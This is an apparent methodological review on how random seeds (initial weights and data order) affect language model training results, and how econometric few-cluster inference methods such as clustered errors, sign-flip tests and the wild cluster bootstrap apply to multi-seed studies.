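Here *a*ᵢ is the effect these weights have under any data order, *b*ⱼ is the effect this order has with any weights, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the effect specific to this combination of weights and order. Let *σ*ₐ², *σ*ᵦ² and *σ*꜀² be their variances. Varying only the weights gives a variance of *σ*ₐ² + *σ*꜀², and varying only the order gives *σ*ᵦ² + *σ*꜀². The sum of these two results includes *σ*꜀² twice, so it is larger than the variance from varying both at once, which is *σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ² + *σ*꜀².

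The combination of initial weights and data order can matter more than either one alone. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained small language models on statements about the geometry of cities and then scored how well each generalised after further training. They crossed the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other initial weights.

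Studies disagree about whether initial weights or data order causes more of the variation between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) cites two studies that found a larger effect of initial weights and one that found a larger effect of data order. Jordan also replicated a finding that changing a single bit of the initial weights makes predictions differ as much as changing the seed does, although this depended on the length of training. If training amplifies any small disturbance, a seed's effect may have little to do with whether its weights or data order are good in themselves.

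### Runs that share weights or data order

Two runs with the same initial weights share the term *a*ᵢ, so their results have a covariance of *σ*ₐ². If *R* runs all start from the same weights, their average has a variance of *σ*ₐ² + (*σ*ᵦ² + *σ*꜀²)/*R* around the procedure's true mean, and adding runs shrinks only the second term.

Suppose that *σ*ₐ² makes up 30% of the variance between fully independent runs. The average of ten runs with the same initial weights is then only as precise as the average of 2.7 independent runs. The usual standard error is also too small by a factor of 2.3, because all ten runs share the same *a*ᵢ and it adds nothing to the spread among them. In Yang and Park's crossing experiment, *σ*ₐ² and *σ*ᵦ² seem to have been small, so sharing one part would have done little harm, but a researcher rarely knows this in advance.

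Runs can share randomness by accident. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights but not the data shuffling, so all three runs in each group trained on the same batches in the same order. The paper discloses this and calls the reported standard deviations a lower bound. Comparing the first few batches of two runs is enough to catch the error.

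Sharing a seed can also make models from different experimental conditions correlated. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained robot-arm controllers on five amounts of data. Among controllers trained from scratch, every model with seed 0 started from the same weights, regardless of the amount of data. A test in one type of controller found weak evidence of a common seed effect, with *p* = 0.03 on the ten object positions shared by all tests and *p* = 0.07 over all positions. Shared seeds help when a researcher compares two conditions within each seed, because a common effect cancels, but they are a problem if the researcher pools the conditions and counts every model as independent.

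PolyPythias includes ten standard runs with 160 million weights, plus six extra runs that each share either starting weights or data order with the original run. Pooling them gives 16 runs, but the original and the six extras are linked. The collection also provides one shuffled dataset per seed, so runs of different sizes with the same seed number probably saw the same text in the same order.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used the six extra runs to separate the effect of initial weights from that of data order. They estimated how far each training text moved the weights towards their final values. Literary texts contributed relatively more early in training, while scientific and technical texts contributed relatively more later. This pattern hardly changed with new initial weights and changed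 somewhat more with a new data order. The comparison is visual and uses three runs of each kind, so it only hints that data order matters more for this measure.

### Fifty Pythia runs

Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 training runs to the five original ones, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes. At each size, they compared test scores, internal representations and weights across the seeds.

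Average accuracy was similar across seeds at every size, except for two runs with 410 million weights. Most of the improvement came after step 1,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every size except the largest, a known problem with small language models.

Runs with similar accuracy still answered many questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs agree on about 62% of the questions. The researchers suspect that kappa peaked early because all the models first settled on the same wrong default answers. Since every comparison involves seed 0, any peculiarity of that run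 affects all of them.

The probes of the models' representations covered seven tasks, including parts of speech, sentence structure, names and sentiment. At every model size, the probes began to improve around step 1,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The directions the probes used also changed most between about steps 1,000 and 10,000, then changed more and more slowly.

The researchers use these results to identify an initial learning phase from step 1,000 to 10,000 and a "critical" phase from step 10,000 to 100,000. The boundaries are rough, and the paper attributes most of the improvement to the second phase in a heading but to the first in the text below it. The representations also change at a rate that roughly follows the learning-rate schedule. The schedule has the same shape in all runs, so it may partly explain why the phases occur at similar times. The phases recur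 across seeds, which shows that the training procedure produces them, but not that they would also appear under a different schedule.

The researchers also report correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between the probe trajectories of different model sizes, with *p*-values below 0.001. These correlations are weak evidence, because measures that share a trend tend to correlate. The *p*-values would also need to allow for dependence between checkpoints.

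### Training maps and outlier runs

To find unusual runs, van der Wal and colleagues first compared final accuracy on four tasks. For each task and model size, they flagged any seed whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the ten-seed mean. Only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model met this criterion, and they were also the only runs whose training loss suddenly spiked.

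The spikes are better evidence than the rule. If scores were normally distributed, about five of the 200 combinations of seed, size and task would fall outside the limits by chance. The rule can also miss real outliers. If two of ten runs were equally bad and the other eight were identical, each bad run would lie only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, because the two bad runs inflate the standard deviation.

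Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a second method in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They summarised each checkpoint by 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, and fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. In this model, every checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics, and the fitted model is used to estimate which states a run passed through. They call the resulting diagram of states and transitions a training map.

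Hu and colleagues trained models with 40 seeds on each of several tasks. On a small arithmetic task, some runs took detours through additional states and needed thousands more passes over the data to generalise. On two image tasks, all 40 runs followed the same path. Removing two stabilising components from one of the image networks made its runs take different paths, and adding such components to the arithmetic network made its runs more alike. Sensitivity to the seed therefore depends on the training setup as well as the task, so researchers cannot assume that an estimate from another study applies to their own.

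Van der Wal and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia runs, using five states for each model size. Nearly every run passed through the states in order, but the two outliers returned to earlier states. The table excludes these outliers and gives the average step of each transition and its standard deviation across seeds, in thousands of steps.

| Weights | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
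|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The transitions may not be distinct events, even though the four smaller sizes look very consistent across runs. In the smallest model, the transitions divide training after step 5,000 into four stretches of 33,000 to 36,000 steps. A five-state model would produce much the same division if the weights drifted at a steady rate. The spread of zero at 160 million weights shows only that every run made the transition between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

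The largest model is far less consistent, even without the outliers. Its first transition came at a mean of 18,000 steps with a standard deviation of 22,600, which is possible only if most runs made the transition early and at least one made it very late. A researcher with one run of this size could be wrong about when the transition typically happens by tens of thousands of steps.

The outliers' maps diverged from the others well before their scores dropped, so the maps might give early warning, but predictions of final performance from part of a run failed until at least step 120,000 of 143,000. With whole runs, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in final scores for the largest model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a regression with four free state counts and ten runs explains 44% of the variance on average even if there is no relationship, and the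 two outliers account for most of the variance.

### Runs become more alike, then less

Scores and probes compress a model's behaviour into a few numbers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full predictions of Pythia runs. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If two runs give token *s* the probabilities *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*), their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

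Σ *p*(*s*) log[*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)], summing over all tokens.

It is zero if the two distributions are identical. The researchers averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, and found four stages:

1. Until about step 16, all runs predict every token with nearly equal probability, so they are similar and hardly change.
2. From step 16 to 256, they quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
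3. From step 256 to 2,000, they quickly become less alike as they begin to use context.
4. After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again, at about the time when the models get better at using long contexts.

Prediction error falls throughout, including in the third stage. The runs are all approaching the true distribution of text while moving away from one another.

In the fourth stage, runs with different seeds become more alike, and larger models do so faster. The smallest models hardly do so at all and finish about as far apart as they began. Predictions for common tokens and grammatical words such as "the" end up similar across seeds. Predictions for nouns, verbs and adjectives vary more, and those for rare tokens end up differing more between seeds than they did before training. A probe tested on rare nouns may therefore need more seeds than one tested on common grammatical words,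 although representations may not vary across seeds in the same way as predictions.

The apparent timing again depends on the measure. These predictions are most alike around step 256, while van der Wal and colleagues found the best agreement on multiple-choice answers around step 1,000. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the learning-rate warm-up may also influence the early stages.

The comparison used only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Five runs form ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. In the largest model, with 410 million weights, seed 3 is an outlier. Including it would tend to make that model look less consistent, so it is unlikely to explain why larger models became more alike.

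### Can noise within one run replace missing seeds?

Checkpoints take far less compute than new runs, so it would be useful to estimate the spread between seeds from the fluctuations within one run. Heineman and colleagues tested this idea with 20 runs of a billion-weight language model. Ten differed in their initial weights and ten in their data order. For each benchmark, the researchers averaged every run's last 20 scores and took the standard deviation of these averages across runs. They compared this with the standard deviation of the last 20 scores within a run, after dividing both by the average score.

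Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise had a correlation of at least 0.9 with seed noise, both when the seed changed only the initial weights and when it changed only the data order. Measuring checkpoint noise therefore takes little compute and shows which benchmarks are unreliable. It doesn't give the size of the seed noise, because the correlation would be just as high if seed noise were three times as large on every benchmark. The correlation is also raised by how widely noise varies between benchmarks. In a related model with 1.5 billion weights, relative checkpoint noise ran from 0.4% on one benchmark to 54% on another. Over such a range, the correlation can be high even when predictions for individual benchmarks are off by a factor of two. Neither group of ten runs varied both the initial weights and the data order, so the experiment did not measure the full spread between seeds.

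Heineman and colleagues also examined how many checkpoints are needed to estimate checkpoint noise. With five, the estimate was almost always within 100% of the reference value, but that is a very loose standard, since it accepts anything from zero to twice that value. With 20, the estimate was within 20% of the reference value at least 95% of the time on most benchmarks. But the reference value came from 30 checkpoints that included those 20, which makes the estimates look more accurate than they are. For 20 independent, normally distributed scores, the probability of being within 20% of the true standard deviation is only 78%. Reaching 95% takes about 50 scores, and more if neighbouring checkpoints are correlated.

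When a level is measured at one checkpoint, the spread between seeds should be at least as large as the noise within a run, because the spread includes each run's fluctuations as well as any lasting differences between runs.

No such limit exists for the timing of a change. Suppose probe accuracy rises by 38 points over 5,000 steps in every run, and the timing of the rise has a standard deviation of 2,000 steps across seeds. Halfway through the rise, runs differ by about 15 points. Once all have levelled off, runs may differ by only one point, as may neighbouring checkpoints within a run. The late checkpoints would look the same if every run had changed at the same step. Noise at the end of one run therefore cannot be used to estimate variation across seeds for a claim about when a procedure usually produces a change.

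### Test-set noise and real differences

Some of the spread between seeds comes from the test set. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, including zero. After 64 passes over the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across seeds, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so most of their advantage was luck with particular images. If run errors on different images are independent, the variance of test accuracy is

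(1/*n*²) Σ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ), summing over the *n* images,

where *ε*ᵢ is the share of runs that get image *i* wrong. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The small remainder implies that accuracy on unlimited new images would vary by only about 0.03 points. For fully trained networks of this kind, seeds mostly change which images a network gets wrong, and barely change how many.

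The result does not hold for runs that end before learning is finished. After four passes through the training data, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points, while the formula predicts 0.22, so some runs really were better than others. These were complete short runs with their own learning-rate schedules, so they are only a rough guide to the early checkpoints of a long run. Jordan also found real differences between runs both when fine-tuning was unstable and when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

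### When single-seed findings fail

Later work makes the exception for new kinds of test data look much more important. Yang and Park trained 278 models that differed only in seed, and the final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to compute an angle between two lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning example used only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across the models.

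By the researchers' threshold, 216 of the 278 models did not generalise at all. A study with one seed would therefore have a 78% chance of concluding that the procedure doesn't produce this ability, and with three seeds there would still be a 47% chance that all of them failed. The researchers tracked the loss and performance on the original tasks over 42 checkpoints, but neither distinguished the models that generalised well from those that didn't.

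The difference in generalisation lay in the models' representations. When Yang and Park trained a poor model to imitate the internal activations of a good one, it later generalised better, but training it to imitate the good model's outputs did not help. Imitating activations also worked in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. Before that intervention, the ten public seeds of the larger model scored between 0.30 and 0.54 on questions that required combining two facts. Runs with different seeds can match on everything the training objective measures and still differ in the structures that interpretability researchers study.

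*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) examines whether vision models can be interpreted by decoding individual image patches. With one setup, three seeds gave three different outcomes, which the paper labels aligned, inverted and unexplainable. A researcher who had only one of these models could have written a confident but misleading account of the procedure.

More ordinary failures occur when an effect is smaller than the spread between seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry's error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 examples. With three new seeds at each size, the average error was flat, between 3.97% and 4.07%. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that repeating the same fine-tuning procedure changed scores about twice as much as expected from the usual sampling error.

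Single-seed findings sometimes hold up. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* repeated its most important experiment with two more seeds, and the main benefit remained. A smaller improvement in verbatim recall appeared in two seeds and reversed in the third. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the point in training when induction heads formed varied little across three seeds in each of six setups.

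The risk can also be concentrated in a narrow range of conditions. For *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small prediction models 50 times at each of nine training-set sizes, with a new sample of data each time. For some methods, the variance between runs peaked at intermediate sizes instead of falling steadily. At the worst point, on bicycle-rental data, a single run had only a 5.9% chance of landing within 10% of the average over all runs. Zhan and colleagues recommend concentrating repeated runs where the variance is high. In a study of training dynamics, that would often mean running extra seeds only until shortly after the expected transition, which takes much less compute than full runs. The shortened runs should keep the full run's learning-rate schedule, and a run that stops before making the transition still counts as an observation.

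## Drawing conclusions from a handful of seeds

Suppose a researcher trains a model with five seeds and measures probe accuracy at all 154 checkpoints of each run. The 770 measurements form what economists call a panel, a dataset in which several units are each observed at many times. Economists have long worked with panels that have few units, because many of their questions are studied with a few decades of yearly data on the 50 US states. Their methods carry over well to claims about a training procedure, which need evidence from several seeds.

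### Each run is a cluster

A cluster is a group of observations that may depend on each other in any way but are independent of the observations in other groups. Economists often treat each state as a cluster, because a state's wages this year resemble its wages last year. In a training study, each run is a cluster and its checkpoints are the observations. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, stress that the unit of inference is the cluster, not the observation. They consider it even more important to report the number of clusters than the number of observations.

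Even weak correlation within clusters can cause large errors. If any two of the *M* observations in a cluster have correlation *r*, the textbook formula understates the variance of the overall average by a factor of 1 + (*M* − 1)*r*. With 154 checkpoints per run and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 8.65, so the standard error is almost three times too small.

Runs are only loosely analogous to states, and some of the differences make inference easier for the researcher. Runs with different seeds are independent by design unless they share initial weights or data order, whereas state economies affect their neighbours. Runs also normally have the same checkpoints, while states differ in size. This helps because MacKinnon and colleagues name differences between clusters, which here are runs or states, as the main reason inference fails for a given number of clusters.

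Economists who study the effects of state laws have two advantages over researchers who study training. They can compare states that passed a law with states that did not, while a training study often has no comparison group because every seed of a procedure goes through the same learning-rate schedule. Economists also know the date of the law, but training researchers usually identify the step at which a change occurred by looking at the trajectories.

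### Testing laws that never existed

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan, in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004), measured how often panel studies find false effects when they ignore serial dependence. Such studies typically estimate a law's effect by subtracting the change in states that didn't pass it from the change in states that did. The researchers took women's weekly earnings in 50 states from 1979 to 1999, picked a year at random, and pretended that a random half of the states had passed a law that year. Since there was no law, a 5% test should have found an effect in about 5% of repetitions, but the usual test found one in about 45%.

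Serial dependence was the cause, since the rate fell to 5% when the imaginary law switched on and off in random years instead of staying in force. Longer series made the problem worse. For 50 states, the test found an effect 8% of the time with 5 years of data, 20% with 11 and 49% with 21.

In the working paper of the same title, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2002) give a formula that explains this pattern. Let *ρ* be the correlation between neighbouring errors and *λ* the correlation between neighbouring values of the explanatory variable. In a long series where both follow first-order autoregressions, the ratio of the estimated variance to the true one is

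(1 − *ρλ*)/(1 + *ρλ*).

If *λ* is zero, the textbook variance is correct however strongly the errors are correlated. But a variable that equals 0 before a law and 1 afterwards changes only once, so its *λ* is close to 1. With *ρ* = 0.8 and *λ* = 1, the ratio is 1/9, so the standard error is a third of what it should be and the false positive rate is 51%. Bertrand and colleagues found a rate of 50% in simulated data with *ρ* = 0.8 and 50 years. A phase of training is the same kind of variable, because each checkpoint comes either before or after the supposed change. Saving more checkpoints along a longer run therefore makes the naive test less reliable.

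Bertrand and colleagues then tried several corrections. One resamples whole states, so that each state's series stays intact, and compares the test statistic with its distribution over the resamples. Another uses clustered standard errors, which allow any pattern of correlation within a state. A third reduces each state's series to one average before the law and one after it, and uses a cut-off suited to the number of states. The table shows how often each method found an effect of the imaginary laws, in percent:

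| States | No correction | Resampling whole states | Clustered standard errors | Before and after averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 39 | 13 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 44 | 22.5 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 38 | 43.5 | 11.5 | 6.8 |

All three corrections work with 50 states. With six states, which is more than the number of seeds in many training studies, resampling whole states is about as bad as no correction. A likely reason is that six random draws with replacement from six states include, on average, only two of the three states with the law and two of the three without it.

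Modelling the dependence did not work well either. After a correction based on a first-order autoregression fitted to the errors of 50 states, the test still detected an effect 24% of the time. The estimated correlation was too low, as it tends to be in short series, and wages did not follow a first-order autoregression.

### What the before–after comparison costs

The method with the most accurate false-positive rate often misses real effects. Bertrand and colleagues added a 2% effect to the wage data for the states with the law. Comparing averages from before and after the law detected this effect in 16% of repetitions with 50 states, 8.8% with 20 and 6.5% with 10. With 10 states, the test therefore found an effect hardly more often when there was one than when there was none.

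Most of this weakness comes from the limited information in dependent observations, which no method can increase. In simulated wages with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring years, even a test that used the true correlations detected the effect in only 32.5% of repetitions, compared with 27.5% for clustered standard errors and 24% for before-and-after averages.

A few seeds can still reveal a large change. If changes vary normally across seeds, a *t*-test with five runs has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the change across seeds. With ten runs, one standard deviation is enough. A rise of 38 percentage points in probe accuracy would usually exceed these thresholds easily, but a two-point difference between phases might not.

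### Clustering and collapsing give the same standard error

When all runs have checkpoints at the same steps, clustering and collapsing work about equally well. Let *d*ᵢ be the average of the measure in run *i* after the supposed change minus its average before, and let *D* be the average of *d*ᵢ over the *G* runs. A regression on all the measurements, with a separate level for each run and one common shift, also estimates the shift as *D*.

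The clustered formula adds up each run's contributions to the error of *D* before squaring them. If a run is above its usual level at 40 consecutive checkpoints, those 40 deviations therefore count as one large error instead of 40 small ones that could cancel. When every run has the same checkpoints, the variance estimate simplifies to

Σ (*d*ᵢ − *D*)²/[*G*(*G* − 1)], summing over the *G* runs,

apart from a correction of less than 1% for data like Pythia's. The square root is *s*/√*G*, the textbook standard error of the *G* differences. The researcher can therefore reduce each run to one number and get the same standard error as from a regression on hundreds of measurements.

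The remaining choice is the multiplier. With six states, three in each group, a *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom is appropriate, and its values exceed 1.96 in absolute value 12% of the time. This is close to the 11.5% in the table for clustered standard errors, so using 1.96 as the cut-off may explain much of their disadvantage.

### Five seeds, worked through

Suppose a researcher decides before training to compare average probe accuracy over steps 10,000 to 20,000 with the average over steps 133,000 to 143,000. Each window contains 11 checkpoints. In this invented example, five seeds give differences of 0.12, 0.05, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.14.

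The average is 0.12, the standard deviation is 0.056 and the standard error is 0.025. The multiplier for five values is 2.78, so the 95% interval is about 0.05 to 0.19. The p-value is 0.009. No single run is responsible for the result, since leaving out one run at a time gives averages between 0.10 and 0.14.

The usual theory behind this interval assumes that the differences are independent draws from one normal distribution. Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t-statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, relax part of that assumption. They build on Bakirov and Székely's result that a *t*-test at the 5% level or stricter has a false positive rate no higher than intended when the observations are independent and normal with a common mean, even if their variances differ. Some runs can therefore be much noisier than others without invalidating the interval. Ibragimov and Müller's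 general method is to divide the data into groups, estimate the quantity of interest in each group, and run a *t*-test on the estimates.

### Does the theory allow for strong dependence within a run?

MacKinnon and colleagues object to the usual justification for this recipe, which holds the number of clusters fixed and lets each cluster grow, so that a central limit theorem makes every cluster's estimate approximately normal. This requires weak dependence within each cluster. A 2011 proof by Bester, Conley and Hansen, which supports using *t* multipliers with clustered standard errors, also requires weak dependence and assumes clusters of equal size. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, call that proof's assumptions "extremely strong".

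The problem appears even in the simplest model of a cluster, where each observation is the sum of a deviation shared by the whole cluster and independent noise. Averaging more observations reduces the noise but not the shared deviation. If that deviation isn't normally distributed, the average isn't either, however many observations the cluster contains. Runs with different seeds fit this model well. One seed may produce an unusually strong representation of grammatical number, which every late checkpoint of its run will reflect.

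For independent seeds, however, the *t*-test has another justification. If the differences *d*ᵢ are normally distributed across seeds, Student's original result applies exactly, regardless of how the checkpoints within a run depend on each other. The objection therefore does not invalidate the *t*-test on one number per run, but it does mean that long windows do not guarantee normality, so the researcher has to consider how the procedure's outcomes vary from seed to seed. The objection is much stronger when a researcher cuts a single run into blocks to serve as clusters, because neighbouring blocks are then independent only if the dependence fades quickly.

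Five values cannot establish that a distribution is normal, and some training outcomes are not normally distributed. Suppose that 80% of seeds gain 15 points and the rest gain nothing, with very little other variation. The average gain is 12 points. In 33% of studies with five seeds, all five succeed, and the researcher reports a narrow interval around 15 that excludes 12. Across all such studies, the 95% interval covers the true average only about two-thirds of the time.

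An outlier can also make the *t* interval too wide. If the run with a difference of 0.20 had shown 0.60 instead, the average would rise from 0.12 to 0.20, but the interval would widen to −0.08 to 0.48, which includes zero. The evidence for a change would seem to disappear because one run had changed more. A study with so few seeds should therefore show the individual differences alongside the interval.

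### Why resampling five runs gives a narrow interval

Resampling the five differences with replacement correctly treats runs as the independent units, but the resulting interval is too narrow. The bootstrap standard error is 0.022 instead of 0.025, because the bootstrap divides the sum of squared deviations by five where the usual formula divides by four. The percentile interval also isn't widened to account for how poorly five values determine the spread between seeds. A normal approximation, 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.022, gives about 0.08 to 0.16, and the exact percentile interval from all 3,125 possible resamples is 0.078 to 0.166. The normal interval is 63% as wide as the *t* interval.

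The interval extends 1.96 × √(4/5), or 1.75, textbook standard errors on each side of the average. A *t* variable with four degrees of freedom lies within ±1.75 about 85% of the time, so for normal data the interval has about 85% coverage instead of 95%.

With three runs, the 95% percentile interval covers the centre of a symmetric distribution 75% of the time. A resample consists of the lowest value three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the interval extends from the lowest of the three values to the highest. It misses the centre whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens with probability 2/8.

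| Runs | Multiplier for a 95% *t* interval | Coverage of a 95% bootstrap interval | Smallest two-sided sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 81% | 0.125 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 85% | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 87% | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 89% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 90% | 0.002 |

The coverages in the table are for normally distributed data and use the normal approximation to the bootstrap. Increasing the number of resamples from 1,000 to a million would not improve them, because resampling only reuses the results from the original seeds.

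### Flipping signs instead

The test in the last column of the table does not assume a normal distribution. Suppose the procedure produces no change, and a run's difference is as likely to be +0.12 as −0.12. Then each of the 32 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the five observed sizes was equally likely. The p-value is the fraction of these patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Here, only the patterns with all plus signs or all minus signs qualify, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

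*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) uses a before–after comparison of this kind as its first example of a randomization test. If the differences are independent and symmetric around zero when there is no change, the test's false-positive rate never exceeds the chosen level for any test statistic, even in tiny samples.

With five runs, a sign-flip test can never give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, however consistent the runs are. If all five differences lay between 0.119 and 0.121, the p-value would still be 0.0625, while the *t*-test would give a tiny one because it assumes the differences are normally distributed. A two-sided sign-flip test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six seeds. Five are enough for a one-sided test, whose smallest p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, if the researcher committed to the direction of the change before seeing the data.

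The test also gives an interval, which contains every possible size of the change that the test does not reject. *Life After Bootstrap* (Toulis, 2019) explains this method for a broader class of these tests. With five runs and a 95% level, the test rejects nothing, so the interval includes every number. At a slightly lower level, the interval is the range of the data, from 0.05 to 0.20. This range has 93.75% coverage, because it misses the true centre only if all five runs fall on the same side of that centre. The coverage does not require symmetry if the claim is about the median seed. With six runs, the range has 96.9% coverage.

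Claims about the average change depend on whether changes are distributed symmetrically across seeds. Suppose 80% of seeds lose one point and the other 20% gain four. The average change is zero, but in 33% of studies with five seeds, every run shows a loss.

### When runs are not quite independent

Sign-flip tests are also sensitive to correlation between runs. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (Cai, 2021) examines a version that uses only the signs. This test works for runs with different distributions, as long as they are independent and symmetric around the same centre. But if even two runs are positively correlated, it produces too many false positives, because correlated runs tend to fall on the same side of the centre.

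If five normally distributed differences come from independent runs and there is no true change, all five have the same sign in 6.25% of studies. If one pair has a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 8.3%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, as could happen when all the runs start from the same weights, it rises to 33%.

Pooling model sizes raises a similar problem, because PolyPythias runs with the same seed number probably share their data order. A researcher who pools all 50 runs can group them by seed number, which gives ten clusters instead of 50. For such cases, MacKinnon and colleagues describe a cautious rule of computing the standard error both by run and by seed number, then using the larger one. This can make the interval wider than necessary, but an interval that is too narrow would be worse.

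### The wild cluster bootstrap

Sign flips also drive the method that MacKinnon and colleagues recommend for most regressions with clustered data, the restricted wild cluster bootstrap. To test for a change across runs, the researcher takes these steps:

1. Fit the regression with the change set to zero, and compute the residuals.
2. For each run, draw +1 or −1 at random and multiply all of that run's residuals by it.
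3. Add the results to the fitted values from step 1 to make an artificial panel.
4. Fit the full regression to this panel, and divide the estimated change by its clustered standard error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and count how often the ratio is at least as large as in the real data, ignoring signs.

Multiplying all of a run's residuals by the same number preserves the dependence between its checkpoints. For the five-seed example, the method is identical to the sign-flip test and again gives a p-value of 0.0625. Flipping the signs of a run's residuals flips the sign of its before–after difference but leaves the squared differences unchanged, so the ratio is larger exactly when the average is further from zero.

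Software may report a different p-value. The formula in MacKinnon and colleagues' 2022 guide counts only artificial ratios strictly larger than the real one. None of the 32 sign patterns produces a larger ratio here, so the formula would give a p-value of zero. With so few runs, the count has to include ties.

Webb proposed replacing the two multipliers with six, which raises the number of possible artificial panels from 32 to 7,776 without adding information from new seeds. This allows p-values below 0.0625, but symmetry alone no longer makes them valid, because they also depend on the accuracy of the bootstrap approximation.

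The wild cluster bootstrap is more useful in complicated regressions, such as one testing whether the rise in accuracy grows with model size after adjusting for learning rate. It handles clusters of unequal size better than resampling whole clusters does, because every artificial panel contains every run once. It still becomes less reliable with fewer clusters, more explanatory variables or greater differences between clusters. In simulations for their 2023 paper, MacKinnon and colleagues found that newer versions, which use estimates that leave out one cluster at a time, did better in such cases. For a plain average over runs with identical checkpoints, leaving out one run at a time gives *s*/√*G* again, so the standard error doesn't change.

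### Comparing two procedures

Many training studies compare two procedures, for example five seeds with a long warm-up and five with a short one. This design is closer to the economists' setting, because the second group shows what would have happened without the intervention. The researcher can again reduce each run to one before–after difference and compare the two groups with a two-sample *t*-test. Ibragimov and Müller (2016) extended their approach to this comparison in *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters*. The extension requires an approximately normal and unbiased estimate from each run, but some runs may be noisier than others.

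A permutation test avoids the assumption of normality. If the length of the warm-up makes no difference at all, the labels "long" and "short" are arbitrary. The researcher can therefore reassign them in every possible way and count how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the one observed. With three runs per group, there are 20 assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four per group, it is 2/70, or 0.029. The p-value can be misleading if the procedures have the same average but different spreads, especially when the groups differ in size.

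Comparing one new run with many old ones saves compute but makes the uncertainty estimates unreliable. The regression fits the single new run's change perfectly, so that run seems to contribute no error. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the clustered standard error can then be too small by a factor of five or more. The wild cluster bootstrap, by contrast, almost never finds an effect. A permutation test with one new run and ten old ones has only 11 possible assignments, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Adding old runs lowers this limit but doesn't show how much the new procedure varies between seeds.

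### Fixing the windows in advance

All of these methods, like the comparison of two periods in a single run, assume that the choice of windows did not depend on the results. In the five-seed example, the researcher chose both windows before training.

The damage is greatest when the researcher chooses a window separately for each run. Suppose accuracy doesn't change and a run's average in each window is independent noise. With one fixed window before and one after, each run shows a rise half the time, and all five runs do so in 3.1% of studies. If the researcher can choose the higher of two later windows in each run, each run shows a rise with probability 2/3, and all five do so in 13% of studies. With ten later windows to choose from, all five show a rise in 62% of studies. Aligning every run at its own apparent jump and then testing whether accuracy rose across the jump has the same flaw.

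Choosing one window for all the runs is less harmful but still invalidates the test. A researcher who tries ten independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one false change. Overlap between the windows lowers that chance, but not to 5%.

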